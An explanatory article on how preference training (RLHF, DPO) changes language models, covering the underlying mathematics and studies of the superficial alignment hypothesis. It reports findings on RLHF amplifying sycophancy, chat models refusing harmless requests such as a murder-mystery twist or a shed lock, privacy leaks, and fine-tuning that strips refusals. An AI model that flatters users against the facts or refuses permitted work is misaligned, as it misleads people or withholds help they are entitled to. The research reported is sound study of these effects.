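# What RLHF changes in a language model: style, substance and learned rules

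## How preference training works, and what counts as style or substance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of its answers is better. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had been trained this way. Most leading assistants since then have been trained with some version of RLHF. Often another AI model now judges the answers, and some versions don't use reinforcement learning, so the broader name "preference training" is more accurate.

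A language model with preference training writes differently from its base model. Its answers are more orderly and usually longer, and it declines some requests. Some researchers hold that the training changes little beyond style, others that it changes what the model says and does. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can trace a particular habit, such as apologising with every refusal, to the reward that produced it. Both disputes depend on how the training works.

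### From base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the sequence of steps that later work treats as classic. The paper's model, InstructGPT, was the forerunner of ChatGPT. One of its test questions can illustrate every step: what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed?

Developers first train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. A base model continues a text plausibly, and what follows a question on the internet may be another question, a joke or a wrong answer. When GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the cannonball would bounce off it. Ouyang and colleagues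 admit that the example is a little unfair, because they had not prompted GPT-3 to answer questions.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It is still trained to predict the next word, but the text now consists of good replies to users' requests. For InstructGPT, hired labellers wrote the replies, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model responds to a question by answering it. Asked about the pumpkin, it might give a direct answer (the pumpkin will smash to pieces) or a hedged one (the outcome can't be predicted accurately because it depends on the ball's weight and speed, the distance and so on).

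A labeller now reads both answers and marks the better one. The chosen and rejected answers form a preference pair. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Two labellers agreed on which answer in a pair was better about 73% of the time.

The pairs then serve to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

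P(hedged preferred to direct) = exp(r(hedged)) / [exp(r(hedged)) + exp(r(direct))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.4 about 60%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The reward model is itself a language model, typically a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It can therefore score answers that no labeller has read, and a preference for hedging learned from answers about pumpkins can carry over to questions about tax or medicine.

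In the last step the SFT model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, in the case of InstructGPT) shifts the model towards answers that score well. The objective has two parts:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. The starting model is normally the SFT model, not the base model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it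 from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Why a small reward can make a rare habit common

This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one again. The proof is short: apart from a constant, the objective equals −β times the divergence between the new model and this very distribution, so it is greatest when the two coincide. The title of one paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, suggests a way to read the formula. The starting model acts as a prior, and the reward as evidence that reweights it.

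The reward sits in an exponent, and there lies the explanation of much that looks odd in trained models. Imagine that the SFT model gives the hedged answer 5% of the time and the direct one 95%, and that labellers prefer the hedge in 60% of comparisons. That is a mild preference, with a score gap of about 0.41. The final rate of hedging then depends on β:

| β | Factor by which the odds of hedging rise | Hedged answers after training |
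|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99% |

So a habit that labellers favour only three times in five can end up in nearly every answer. Disagreement among labellers doesn't prevent this, because the reward model learns their average preference and the optimiser then favours the habit on every prompt where that preference appears. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that if two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value they describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. They also show that for a rare answer to overtake a common one, β must fall below the difference in reward divided by the difference in the logarithms of the starting probabilities, which is about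 0.14 in the pumpkin example.

If two answers have equal rewards, however, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was after SFT, at any value of β. So a habit from SFT can survive into the finished assistant even if the reward doesn't favor it.

Real models spread their probability over countless answers, and a habit such as hedging belongs to a whole class of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the change for a class. If p is the share of answers that show the habit at the start, then (with β as defined above; theirs is its inverse)

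change in the share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers with the habit, and m₀ is the same average over answers without it. If the starting model never shows the habit, p is zero and the optimum contains none of it either. A habit can spread even if the reward doesn't favour it directly. For example, if hedged answers tend to be long and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, hedging will spread along with length. Because the averages are of exponentials, a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh many ordinary ones, so the direction of the change in the habit's frequency may even flip as β shrinks.

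An actual training run only approaches this ideal optimum. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or to agree with them against the facts. They sorted prompts containing a user's mistake by whether a reward model, on average, scored agreement above correction. They then used the reward model to select the best of N answers from an SFT model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. The SFT model's parameters stayed fixed, so the test isolated the effect of the reward model's selection. A matching checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one stage of training) that had gone through PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT checkpoint.

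### The same objective without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective from preference pairs alone. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the optimum around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + β × log Z(x)

They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice, cancels. The formula then gives the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other in terms of only the model in training and the starting model. DPO adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the labels favour the hedge over the direct answer, the hedge becomes more probable relative to the direct answer than it was in the starting model. The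 update is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

DPO and PPO can produce different models even though they share an objective. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while PPO keeps sampling from the model being trained. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers, but lowers the chosen one less. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly ones that appear in no preference pair.

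### Style and substance

Style is how an answer is presented, including its wording, tone, length, layout and stock phrases. Substance is what an answer says or does, including its facts, reasoning and judgments, and whether it helps or refuses. GPT-3's magnetic pumpkin is an error of substance, which a change of tone would not correct. Lambert illustrates style with two replies that give nearly the same advice to someone panicking about a presentation. One curtly recommends practice and sleep and says to stop overthinking, while the other sympathises before recommending a practice run and rest.

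Another of Lambert's pairs, meant to show a difference in format, also differs in content. An early model answers a question about sleeping better with one sentence on regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The later-style answer is longer, with headings and bullet points, and it adds recommendations to get morning light and to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

A hedge is even harder to classify as style or substance. InstructGPT's answer to the pumpkin question opened with a hedge, that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, and ended with a list of likely outcomes that included complete obliteration. The hedge is just padding to a reader who skips it and gets the right idea from the list. But it also makes a poor claim about how predictable the world is.

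A refusal usually has both style and substance. The substance is the withholding of help, and the apology and stock phrases are style. A model can decline without apologising, or apologise and then comply, so a study that counts apologies has not measured refusals. A confident tone is only style if readers discount it. If a model is right six times in ten on some type of question, "it probably will" reflects its accuracy and "it will" overstates it.

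The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that knowledge and ability come from pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format. These cases matter because the hypothesis depends on where one draws the line between style and substance. In the appendix *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert objects to the word "just", arguing that style is bound up with what the information is. That is fair for the hedge and the confident tone, but much less convincing for bold type. A sensible measurement scores how something is presented separately from what it claims wherever possible.

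### What it means to say that a model learned a rule

People who use chat models soon notice patterns, such as a model saying there is no single answer when a question looks open-ended. Saying that the model has learned this as a rule could mean any of three things.

A modest, descriptive claim is that the rule predicts what the model does, including on prompts that weren't used to formulate it. Counting outputs is enough to test this. A causal claim is that a particular reward produced the behaviour, which would be weaker or absent if only the reward were different. The strongest evidence for this comes from retraining. A mechanistic claim is that something inside the model corresponds to the rule, and that researchers could find it and change the behaviour by changing it.

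InstructGPT's hedging shows why a behaviour, its cause and its mechanism need separate evidence. Ouyang and colleagues observed the hedging in use and printed an example, but did not measure how often it occurred. They suspect that it arose partly because they told labellers to reward epistemic humility and the reward model picked this up. That is plausible and agrees with the arithmetic above, but they did not test it by training a second model under different instructions. The hedging could also have come from the SFT examples, which labellers wrote too. The same researchers suspect that the model accepts false premises because the training prompts contained too few examples of them, which would be a cause other than the reward. Their evidence does not show how the network produces either behaviour. The formula for the optimum contains only a multiplier for each answer, not rules. A regularity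 appears when the reward model scores similar answers similarly, and whether the trained network stores it in a compact form is a separate empirical question.

### Why comparing a base model with a chat model is not enough

Many studies make the easiest comparison, between a base model and the finished assistant. In an example from Lambert, the models are asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then rambles through executive orders, gambling law and plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. SFT alone teaches a model to use the format of Tülu's answer, so the comparison cannot show what preference training did.

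Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Prompting therefore closed part of the gap without any further training. SFT improved on prompting, and PPO improved on SFT, so comparing the original GPT-3 with the final InstructGPT model measures the combined effect of all three.

Training recipes have since added more stages. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, with two rounds of each. Some developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and distil them into one. Kimi K3 was distilled from nine specialists.

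The stages also overlap. In rejection sampling, a reward model picks the best of several answers and the developers then run ordinary SFT on those picks, so the model learns preferences by imitation. Much SFT data now comes from other assistants. Tülu 3's set, for example, drew on GPT-4o and other models. A model can therefore acquire another model's preference-trained habits before it is trained on any preference pairs itself.

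Comparing a model's checkpoints just before and after preference training largely isolates what that training changed. Lambert asks the Tülu 3 70B model what RLHF is, once after SFT and again after DPO. The SFT checkpoint replies in four paragraphs of prose. The DPO checkpoint gives a longer reply with numbered lists, bold labels and separate parts on applications and challenges, though Lambert judges the information to be similar. This is only one prompt, which Lambert chose, but the two checkpoints share their pretraining and SFT data, so neither can account for the lists.

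## Is the change only style? Word-by-word comparisons, prompts and small datasets

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its usual wording. It holds that knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment, their word for all later training, teaches the model which formats to use with people. They reasoned that if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

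The researchers tested this with exactly 1,000 examples. The answers came from Stack Exchange (400), wikiHow (200), a Reddit forum for short fiction (150) and a collection of language tasks (50), and the researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on this set, using SFT alone. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

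These assistants date from April 2023 and were built on different pretrained models. LLaMA may have been the better base model, so LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 doesn't show that RLHF had added little to DaVinci003. In a cleaner comparison, the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset tended to give worse answers than LIMA. That is good evidence that a few careful examples can beat many careless ones in SFT, but it doesn't show what preference training would have done after that.

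Even in a small dataset, a handful of examples appears to have had some effect on substance as well as style. In 13 of the 1,000 examples, the assistant partly or wholly declined a harmful request and explained why. After training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### Ranking the chat model's words with the base model

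Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing a chat model with its base model token by token. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. The chat model first answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. For each position in the answer, the researchers then gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model also ranked that token first, marginal if the token ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

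Over 1,000 questions, Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7% of its chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in the top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5–7% that Lin and colleagues give for the three pairs of models they compared. In one answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all at unshifted positions.

Most of the shifted tokens were related to style or safety. "Thank" and "Hello" open an answer politely, "Here" and "1" introduce lists, and "Rem" begins the word "Remember", which leads into a closing reminder. "However", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog" (the start of "apologise" or "apology") appear in warnings and refusals. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant and that the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model.

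The two models also differ less as the answer gets longer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranks better than fifth on average in the base model's list of likely next tokens, and by the end the base model gives that choice a probability close to 1. Some of this is to be expected of any two language models, because the more text they both have to go on, the less their continuations are likely to differ.

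Of the three pairs, only Llama 2's involved preference training. Its chat version went through SFT and then RLHF, while Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct had only SFT. The proportion of shifted tokens was similar in all three pairs, and many of the frequently shifted words were the same. The pattern can therefore arise without preference training. Because no pair compared an SFT checkpoint with the same model after preference training, the figures can't show what preference training added.

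### How one token can reverse an answer

Suppose someone asks how to pick the lock on their own garden shed. The base model would most likely begin with "First" and give instructions. It ranks "Sorry" fiftieth, with a probability of 0.1%. The chat model begins with "Sorry" 99% of the time, then uses 39 more tokens to decline to help with picking locks and suggest having a locksmith come out. Once "Sorry" is there, the base model also ranks each of those 39 tokens first, because text that opens with an apology usually continues that way.

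By Lin and colleagues' measure, 97.5% of this answer's tokens are unshifted, well above the average for Llama 2. Yet the user asked for instructions and got a refusal. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both models assign the same probabilities to the last 39 tokens, those factors cancel, and the first token alone makes the refusal 0.99/0.001 = 990 times as probable in the chat model as in the base model.

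The measure has this blind spot because the base model receives the chat model's text so far at each position, including the change of direction it would not have made itself. Lin and colleagues add to the problem by counting safety disclaimers as stylistic tokens, even where the disclaimers withhold help.

The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba showed in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) how much a few tokens can affect the performance of real models. The team studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, applied directly to a base model with no preference stage. In one version of Qwen2.5 32B, training left the model's probabilities almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions. The base model solved about 8% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the trained one solved about 25%.

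The team then let the base model write the solutions and used the trained model's token only where the two models differed strongly. Replacing an average of 38 tokens, under 4% of a solution, raised the score to the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brought its score back down to 8%. Most of these replacements looked reasonable to a reader, so a token that seems interchangeable with another can evidently lead to a different solution.

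The same experiments give some support to the superficial alignment hypothesis, because training mostly promoted continuations that were already likely. Where the two models differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the share of shifted tokens as a measure of how superficial a change is. It applies Lin and colleagues' method to models trained for mathematics and reasoning. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, which is close to the result for Llama 2's chat version. (GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, produced smaller shifts.) We therefore can't use the share of shifted tokens to distinguish teaching a model to chat from teaching it to solve problems.

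### Getting an assistant's manner from a prompt

If tuning mostly supplies a style, a prompt might supply it too. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, URIAL, which contains general instructions for an assistant and three questions with example answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, go through numbered points and close with a short summary. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

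GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Base model with a bare template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

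With the two stronger base models, a one-page prompt did slightly better than the developers' own tuning. Plain-style examples without the instructions raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18.

It is less clear how much of the gain was style. The score for factual accuracy rose from 3.56 with the plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL, though the model's parameters were the same. Either the fuller format led the model to use more of what it had learned, or GPT-4 rated polished answers as more accurate than they were. Lin and colleagues found that the prompted models were still weak at coding and mathematics, and they accept that such tasks may still need tuning.

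Two of their own examples also fit badly with the idea that tuning affects only style. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name as Meta, while the version with SFT answered that the name had not changed. Llama 2 70B Chat, which had also gone through RLHF, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Both are changes for the worse, the first in the content of the answer and the second in whether the model does the task.

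Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on a harder benchmark, MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. With URIAL, the base versions of Llama 2 70B and an early Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, kept up with their official tuned versions on the first turn, but every other base model trailed its tuned version. The gap was wider on the second turn. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

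URIAL's examples have only one turn each, so some of the second-turn weakness comes from the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. The tuned models had generally gone through both SFT and preference training, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from each.

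They also found that part of URIAL's success comes from how the base model picks its tokens. With Lin and colleagues' settings, which always take the most probable token and penalise repetition, a later Mistral 7B scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. A base model that rambles may therefore need better settings more than tuning.

One of their tests does support the idea that examples convey a manner of answering. When they deleted the questions from URIAL and left only the three answers, the same Mistral model scored 6.94, almost as high as the 6.99 it scored with the full prompt. But when they moved each answer to a different question, the score fell to 5.04, below what the model scored without examples.

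### Borrowing a few words from a small chat model

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) presents a method based on the finding that few tokens shift. A large base model writes the answer, but whenever the probability of its most likely next token drops below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%, a much smaller chat model supplies a word before the base model continues. Fei and colleagues chose this trigger because a base model's top token tends to have a low probability where the chat version's predictions differ. In their analysis, a threshold of 50% caught more than 80% of the shifted positions while covering only 11% of all positions.

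The small model ended up supplying around 10% of the tokens. Average scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge were as follows:

| Models (large, small) | Large base model alone | Small chat model alone | The two combined | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

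Using a bigger chat model as the helper made little difference, but using a bigger base model raised the scores considerably. The method even worked across model families, with Llama 2's 7B chat model helping the Gemma 2 base model. These results suggest that most of the ability came from pretraining and that the small chat model contributed something fairly generic.

Even so, the small chat model's words could change the answer. In one problem, a girl eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama 2 70B on its own added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered that they ate 3 in total. When the small chat model supplied opening words about solving the problem step by step, Llama 2 70B worked out 1, 2 and 3 slices and answered 6. The base model could already do this arithmetic, as the hypothesis would predict. Still, words that look like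 style gave the user a right answer instead of a wrong one.

A chat model's habits can also impair its reasoning. Another test describes several people who each either flip a coin or leave it alone, and asks which side is up at the end. The large chat models tended to reply that the chance of tails was 50%. The combined models gave this stock response less often and beat the large chat model by 19 percentage points for Llama 2 and 31 for Gemma 2. Fei and colleagues worked with finished chat models, so their results can't show whether SFT or preference training caused the habit.

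### Retraining only the last layer

The experiments so far treat superficial change as whatever a few examples or a few words can bring about. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define it by where in the network it can happen. A language model computes its scores for the next token as

scores = W × f(text)

where f stands for all the layers that process the text and W for the final layer, which converts the result into one score per token. Chen and colleagues kept f as it was in the base model and trained only a correction to W, so that the base model's probabilities came as close as possible to the chat model's. They call whatever this correction can capture superficial knowledge, because it can change which token the model picks but not how the network relates the words of the text to one another.

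They tried this with Llama 2 at two sizes. The first figure in each cell is for the 7B model and the second for the 13B model:

| Test | Base model | Base model with corrected last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct answers | 4% / 7% | 14% / 23% | 23% / 32% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 34% / 23% | 66% / 55% | 68% / 71% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 66% / 80% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
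| ToxiGen, toxicity score | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Across both model sizes, the last layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics, 78% of its gain in truthfulness, and all of its gain on the two safety tests. It did better in mathematics than URIAL or fine-tuning on the LIMA examples. Despite the 13 refusals among the LIMA examples, the 7B model gave harmful answers more often after fine-tuning on them (84%, against 66% for the base model). Chen and colleagues trained the correction on questions from the same four datasets, which may have given it some advantage.

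One example shows what correcting the last layer could not recover. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the corrected last layer, it sets the problem out properly and finds the three subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The chat model gets the right total, $694. The correction supplied the layout, which was enough to fix the method but not the final sum, which depends on several earlier numbers at once.

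The pattern was similar in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the base and chat models differed most and the correction removed nearly all of the difference. It removed less later in the answer. Lin and colleagues observed that the differences fade as an answer goes on, but the smaller differences that remain are harder to reproduce with a shallow change, so they aren't necessarily trivial.

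"Superficial" here means that a change to one layer can reproduce the behaviour. By that definition, the step from answering harmful requests to refusing them is wholly superficial, yet it is also about as large a change of substance as a chat model can undergo. The finding is better evidence that refusal is easy to add and remove. Chen and colleagues found that some further fine-tuning raised the 7B chat model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%, and that attaching a version of the extracted correction lowered it to 8%. Llama 2's chat models had gone through both SFT and RLHF, and the method can't separate their effects.

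### Gains that continue with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the corollary about small datasets on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on steadily larger sets, from 100 examples up to as many as 10,000. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

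where b depends on the model and the task. On such a curve each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, and there is no point at which the gains simply stop.

They then sorted the mistakes in mathematics and multi-step questions into format errors and reasoning errors. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would expect. Reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew, and they tracked the total number of mistakes more closely than format errors did.

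They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given LIMA's instructions for judges, preferred the first model's answer 84% of the time and the second's less than 1% of the time. LIMA's evidence consisted mainly of such preference judgments, which can evidently favour style over correctness on questions with a checkable answer. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model.

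Raghavendra and colleagues also challenged the claim that knowledge comes only from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and fine-tuned the model on them. It then correctly answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the year's most streamed song. A copy that was first trained on multi-step questions about older facts reached 81% and 55% after the same fine-tuning. The earlier training had made it better at absorbing and using new facts.

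That is strong evidence against the literal hypothesis that later training teaches only a choice of format. Still, more examples might make an existing skill more reliable without creating a new one, and a curve of accuracy against data can't rule this out. All these experiments used SFT, and Raghavendra and colleagues leave open how RLHF would affect the results.

The first part of Lambert's objection to the phrase "just style" is that style has value. People happily buy a good retelling of something they already know, and RLHF is worthwhile if it makes a model more enjoyable to use. Lambert's example is the Llama 3 Instruct models, which did extremely well on Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. The accepted explanation is that they were more succinct and clever than other models of the time. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks style is unimportant, but it doesn't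 contradict the superficial alignment hypothesis, because style could matter a great deal and still be all that changes.

The second part does bear on the hypothesis. Lambert argues that RLHF, when done well, improves models' scores on popular tests and so affects capability as well as presentation. The evidence is mixed, because many of the largest gains came on tests graded by another language model, where longer and more elaborate replies can easily inflate the scores. Lambert also quotes a note from Alibaba reporting that applying DPO after SFT to its early Qwen models improved results when people judged the answers but worsened them on benchmarks. That comparison comes closer than most of the others to isolating preference training, and it suggests that the training made the models less capable. Developers have since learned to watch for this problem. Olmo 3's developers chose a final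 checkpoint that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over ones that did best on chat tests.

### How short a program can adapt the model?

By 2026 the two sides were often arguing about different things, because nobody had said exactly what "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. Take a task T, such as school mathematics, and a target score δ, such as 90% correct. The complexity of the task, given a model, is

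C(T at δ | model) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to the model

Without a model, a program that solves school mathematics problems written in ordinary English would presumably have to be very long. The hypothesis is then that, for many such difficult tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot program length against score instead of setting a cutoff for either.

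This puts earlier arguments on one scale. A program can contain a prompt, as with URIAL, a few training examples with the instructions to fine-tune on them, as with LIMA, or a set of small changes to the model's parameters. Its length is the size of the script plus the compressed text or numbers it carries. Standard software libraries and the model itself don't count. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so each working program gives only an upper limit on that length.

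They measured three models, SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B, on school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following precise instructions. Before adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. The shortest successful programs were small. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and another of similar size raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. These results favour the hypothesis, because half a kilobyte can't hold much mathematics or French, and nearly everything else must have been in the base model already.

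The upper end of the curve fits better with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues. With a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of an image file, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% in mathematics, and much longer programs hardly improved on this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the best possible performance may require far more information. Their definition accommodates both findings, because a task can require little information to do fairly well and a great deal to do almost perfectly. This makes the hypothesis weaker, since it no longer rules out what its critics had observed.

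They criticize Chen and colleagues more strongly. Retraining the last layer of Olmo 3 7B gave neither a short program nor a good score, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what one layer can express. The last layer holds a number for every combination of a token and an internal dimension, so a change confined to it can be shallow and still very large. By this standard, the part of the mathematics gain that the last layer did not recover may still be superficial, because a short program of another kind might recover it.

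Comparing checkpoints gives evidence for both sides. With random parameters, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% in mathematics, whatever the program. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its own maximum. After the developers' later training, a program of around 10,000 bits was enough to get nearly the best result from either model.

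The first of these steps supports the hypothesis, because it shows that pretraining makes good performance possible. The second fits the idea that later training makes existing ability easy to reach, but it also shows how much work that can take, since the program that later training made unnecessary was gigabytes long for SmolLM3. Later training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following instructions, which looks more like added ability than a choice of format. However, the later training had included the training data for both tests.

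The comparison also treats all the later training as one block, so the contribution of preference training remains unknown. In addition, the length of a program measures how much information a change takes, not what kind of change it is. For example, the instruction "Refuse every question about locks." has 34 characters, or 272 bits uncompressed. Adding it to the prompt of a model that follows its instructions would reverse the substance of every answer about locks.

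## What changes in the content and range of answers

To see what preference training adds, researchers need to test the same model as a base model, after SFT, and after preference training on top of SFT. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) did this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* with four small models (Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama 7B). They used about 100,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, taken from Anthropic's HH dataset. In SFT, the models learned to imitate the answer people preferred in each pair. The researchers then trained one copy of each SFT model with PPO and another with DPO, and tested every version in five areas.

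| Area | Test | Change from base model to preference-trained model | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue 1,200 sentences that easily provoke abuse; a detector scores the worst of five attempts | No clear change | A slight rise in SFT, then a fall under PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement up 150%, from under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Mostly SFT |
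| Ethics | Judge whether 983 wrong actions are against morality | Missed wrongs down from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Keep back personal details that the user asked it to protect, in 1,800 prompts | Leaks up 12% | Mostly PPO and DPO |

The figures of 150%, 25% and 12% are averages over the four models and both methods. All of these tests, except perhaps the toxicity test, measure substance, so the training clearly changed more than just style.

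The stereotype and ethics results may both come from the model answering yes more often, though. Yes is always the bad answer in the stereotype test and always the good answer in the ethics test, where every action is wrong, so this change alone would make a model look more prejudiced in the first and more moral in the second. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy caused the rise in stereotypes, and they similarly attribute the privacy leaks to a greater readiness to do what the user has just asked. They don't apply this explanation to the ethics result, but they can't rule it out because the test includes no harmless actions.

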